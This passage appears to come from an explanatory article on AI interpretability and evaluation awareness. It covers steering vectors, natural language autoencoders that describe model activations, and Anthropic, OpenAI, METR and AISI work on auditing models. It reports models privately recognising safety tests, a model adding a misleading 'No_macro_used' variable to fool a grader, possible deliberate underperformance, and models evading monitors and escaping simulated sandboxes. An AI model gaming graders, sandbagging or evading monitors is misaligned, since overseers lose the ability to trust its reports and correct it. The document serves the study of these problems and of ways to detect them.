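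Steering with a random vector of the same length would show whether any disturbance has this effect, but not whether the original vector represents caution rather than recognition of a test. A better check is to subtract the original vector in conversations that the model doesn't take for tests. In the hypothetical case, the model would misbehave there too, even though there was no recognition to remove.

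The 8% figure isn't an estimate of how often Sonnet 4.5 misbehaves in real use. It could be too high because of side effects, or too low because the subtraction removed only part of the model's recognition that it was being tested. But it does show that nobody should have taken the 0% at face value, which is enough to make it one of the clearest cases of work on internals changing how people read a pre-release test.

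Evaluation awareness can also make a model look worse than it is. OpenAI studied models that reason a lot about what an evaluator wants, and found that they respected warnings more often in production than in comparable tests. This seems to depend partly on what a model thinks the test is about. Models with better test scores still tended to do better in production, so the tests remained useful for comparing models even where the rates they measured were inaccurate.

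Models now commonly write that they suspect they are being tested. According to Exame's *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026), an OpenAI study that November checked how often six models wrote that they might be in an evaluation. They did so in 57% to 83.7% of attempts at one test, depending on the model, and in 4.6% to 23.5% of the sessions examined from real use of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Such a count misses any suspicion that a model doesn't write down.

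### Training a model to describe activations

To build a steering vector, someone must already suspect what the model is representing. The natural language autoencoder, which helped agents in the auditing game of 2026, can be used without such a suspicion. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues build it from two copies of the model being studied.

The first copy, the verbaliser, gets a fixed prompt asking it to describe a vector. The researchers insert the activation $h$ into this prompt, in the place where the vector for one token would normally go, and the verbaliser writes a description $z$ of up to about 500 tokens. The second copy, the reconstructor, keeps only the layers up to the one that $h$ came from. It reads $z$ without seeing $h$ and outputs its own estimate, $\hat{h}$. Training tries to make the two vectors match:

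$$L = \mathbb{E}\big[\lVert h-\hat{h}(z)\rVert^2\big]$$

The reconstructor learns through small corrections that move its output towards the right vector. The verbaliser can't learn this way because its output consists of words, which can't be changed by small amounts. It learns by reinforcement learning instead, with $-\lVert h-\hat{h}\rVert^2$ as its reward, so descriptions that lead to better reconstructions become more likely.

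An untrained verbaliser writes nonsense because it has never received an activation from the middle of a network in place of a word. The researchers therefore had Claude Opus 4.5 read passages of text and list what a language model would be "thinking about" where each passage broke off, then trained both copies on these lists. At that stage, the descriptions accounted for 30–40% of the variance in the activations. Reinforcement learning raised this to 60–80%, so the descriptions still leave out 20–40% of the variance, a share similar to what the dictionaries for Claude 3 Sonnet left out.

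The formula doesn't require the description to be true, or even to be in English, so the two copies could in principle develop a private code. In early experiments without the head start, some runs degenerated into garbled text while the reconstructions kept improving. The researchers checked the finished version for a code by paraphrasing descriptions, shuffling their points and translating them into French. Reconstruction got only slightly worse, which suggests that the ordinary meaning of the words carries most of the information. The head start also taught the verbaliser to write in the style of somebody reporting on a model's thoughts, and the researchers accept that this introduces biases they can't identify.

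Better evidence comes from editing the descriptions. In one set-up, a user asked Opus 4.6 for a random odd number, while hidden instructions stated that even numbers would earn a reward. The model nearly always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. The researchers took a description of the activations, changed "reward" to "penalty", ran both versions through the reconstructor, and used the difference as a steering vector. Odd answers became much more common, and a random vector had less effect. Since the edit didn't tell the model which number to give, the description had apparently captured something that the model used in choosing. (The set-up is fragile. The researchers couldn't reproduce the original behaviour through Anthropic's public interface.)

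### What Claude Opus 4.6 left unsaid

One of Anthropic's safety tests checks whether a model resorts to blackmail when it learns that an engineer called Kyle is about to have it replaced and is having an affair. In one transcript, Opus 4.6 declined, and its written reasoning contained no hint that it suspected a test. But the verbaliser's description of its activations included the sentence "This feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me".

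One striking transcript proves little, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues measured how often this happened. They picked 50 random tokens from each of the model's responses, had the verbaliser describe the activation at each one, and used a language model to judge whether the description referred to a test. A single positive among the 50 was enough to flag the transcript. Anthropic gives some of the resulting rates:

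| Source of the transcripts | Flagged |
|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark | 26% |
| Safety test for destructive actions while coding | 16% |
| Conversations from real users of Claude | under 1% |

In the test for destructive actions, Opus 4.6 never wrote that it suspected anything. The researchers applied the method to 16 evaluations in all. The flagged share exceeded 5% on ten of them, and on seven of those ten the model's text contained no mention of a test.

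A rule of "any of 50" could easily produce false alarms. If the judge wrongly flagged one description in a thousand, about 5% of transcripts would be flagged by accident:

$$1-(1-0.001)^{50} \approx 4.9\%$$

The rate of under 1% for real conversations implies an error rate below about one in 5,000 on that kind of text. This is less reassuring for benchmarks, because their questions look like exam questions. The judge was supposed to count a description that names a benchmark, such as "GPQA-style question", and ignore one that only mentions the format of a chemistry exam. The distinction is subtle, but two of the researchers checked 186 descriptions by hand and agreed with the judge on 97%.

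The kind of recognition also matters. A model that identifies a famous coding benchmark may have been trained on thousands of discussions of it, and is unlikely to write different code as a result. Recognising a safety test is more worrying, because the model could then pass by hiding what it would otherwise do. A flag doesn't show whether the recognition changed the model's behaviour. Finding out requires intervening, as Lindsey's team did.

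The researchers have no direct way to check what the model believed, so they looked at whether their measurements moved as expected. When Claude rewrote the prompts of 11 evaluations to look more like ordinary requests, the flagged share fell or stayed the same on every one, though several of the changes were within the noise. On six evaluations, the share rose when they steered Opus 4.6 towards "this is a test" and fell when they steered it the other way. The steering result is perhaps weaker evidence than it looks. Adding a direction to the activations and then detecting more of it with a tool that reads activations shows that the two methods agree, but both could be tracking talk about tests instead of a belief that one is under way.

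In the blackmail test, the model wrote that it suspected a test more often than the verbaliser detected that suspicion. Even tokens right next to the written suspicion had descriptions that didn't mention it. Fifty tokens are a small sample of a response several thousand tokens long, but sampling can't explain the misses on neighbouring tokens. The method therefore misses some cases, and a rate of 16% doesn't mean that the model thought it was in a test 16% of the time. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recommend using the figures only to compare one test or condition with another.

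### Descriptions that are wrong

The verbaliser often makes false claims about a text, and further training did not make them less frequent. Given a passage about Korean royal records, it named a particular chronicle that the passage didn't mention. In another case, it quoted the phrase "Wearing my white jacket" from a text that contained nothing like it.

In these descriptions, claims about a text's general theme are right more often than claims about names or quotations, and a claim that recurs over several neighbouring tokens is more likely to be true. Deleting a true claim from a description harms the reconstruction more on average than deleting a false one, but this can't show whether a particular claim is true. Anthropic's researchers read the descriptions for recurring themes and try to confirm anything important by other means.

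All these rules come from claims about the text, which anyone can check by reading it, unlike a claim such as "the model suspects a test". The verbaliser is itself a large language model, so it might find traces of a blackmail plot in an activation, infer that a model *would* be suspicious, and report suspicion that the activation doesn't contain. A linear probe is too simple to do much inference of this kind. The verbaliser could also miss information that the model does hold. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues suggest that a model may hold some information, such as the trigger of a planted backdoor, in a form it can't put into words.

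A case from the audit of Opus 4.6 shows why a second method helps. The researchers gave the model a sum whose answer was 491 and a rigged calculator that returned 492. The model reported 491 and didn't mention the conflict, despite instructions to report results accurately. Some descriptions referred to deception, but only at the token where the model gave its answer, and nothing earlier suggested a plan. An attribution graph then showed that the model had worked out the answer before calling the tool and had relied more heavily on its own result. The researchers concluded that it had registered the discrepancy without planning to deceive.

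### Internal evidence in release decisions

Anthropic used the method in its audits of Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview before their release. In the best example from Mythos Preview, which comes from training, the model was told to finish a task without macros but used one anyway, and added a variable to its script called "No_macro_used", set to true. The verbaliser described the variable as a way to mislead whoever graded the task, although the model had written nothing to that effect. Anyone comparing the script with the instructions could have caught the cheating, but the descriptions added evidence about the variable's purpose.

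OpenAI's published approach to measuring alignment depends much more on behaviour. It consists of fixed tests, observation of models during training and in real use, and AI agents that try to provoke misbehaviour. The system cards (safety documents released with the models) for GPT-6.2 describe behavioural tests of whether agents get around restrictions, conceal obstacles from users, take destructive actions or carry out unauthorised requests from other agents. Of the two companies, only Anthropic describes evidence from activations as a regular part of its audits, and it uses that evidence mainly to help people interpret behavioural results.

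The limits of those results appear in Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026), which covers Claude Mythos 5 and an unreleased model. The Japanese technology site ITmedia noted that Anthropic had raised its rating of the risk from misalignment since February, from "very low" to "low". One central claim is that severe, pervasive and undetected misalignment is very unlikely. Anthropic gives four reasons: its experience with earlier models, its experiments with deliberately bad training, the details of how it trained these models, and its alignment assessment. It judges that each reason alone makes such misalignment "unlikely" or only "somewhat unlikely". Several moderate reasons can add up to a strong one, but only if they don't share a weakness. Evaluation awareness could be such a weakness, because the earlier models also went through tests that they might have recognised.

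Kumari reports in *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable* that Anthropic acknowledges its models may recognise tests more consistently than its researchers think, and that its ways of measuring this are imperfect. The company adds that a model could deliberately score badly on a test of dangerous capabilities, either because someone instructed it to or for reasons of its own.

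In October, METR published an outside review by Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. The reviewers agreed, as their best guess, that the risk of catastrophic harm was low, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that its methods would have detected a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version, they thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

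The review was fairly light. Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, and Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted what they wrote. Anthropic redacted nothing, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions.

Their verdict is an inability argument, so it weakens as models become more capable, even if the models' intentions are no worse. A model that underperforms on purpose would also make the argument look stronger than it is. Detecting deliberate underperformance is therefore one of the more valuable things a method for reading a model's internals could do, and it doesn't require a complete list of features.

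### When written reasoning stops being enough

For everyday monitoring, companies rely heavily on the text that models write while they reason, which can be read without special tools. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has been studying how long this will last. *Loss of Oversight* (Taylor, Heitmann et al., May 2026) uses 25 expert interviews to describe how models might become harder to audit and monitor. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., December 2026) reports from the institute's pre-release tests that many of the properties that make models easy to monitor were weakening, some faster than expected.

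Models increasingly solve hard problems without writing out any reasoning, and they have become better at controlling what their reasoning shows when asked to. When AISI told recent models to escape from weak simulated sandboxes, they got past an actions-only monitor more often than earlier models had. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (AISI, 2026) concludes that other methods cannot yet fully replace visible reasoning.

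Visible reasoning is an imperfect guide. In a 2025 Anthropic experiment reported by Exame, researchers slipped hints into test questions, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hints it used only 25% of the time on average. Seeing more reasoning can even make a monitor perform worse. In one British simulation, GPT-6.2 Astra missed 19% of a related model's violations when it saw only the actions, and 51% when it could also read the full reasoning. OpenAI didn't explain the increase, but the reasoning may have given the monitor plausible excuses. In other experiments, reading the reasoning exposed problems that the actions alone did not, so the simulation doesn't show that monitors should ignore it.

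As written reasoning becomes less reliable, monitors that read activations become more attractive. Probes use little enough compute to run on every token, but they detect only properties chosen in advance. A natural language autoencoder doesn't have that limit, but it generates about 500 tokens for every activation it describes, or about five million for a 10,000-token transcript. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider it impractical to read a whole transcript this way at around that length, and an agent that works for hours can produce far longer transcripts.
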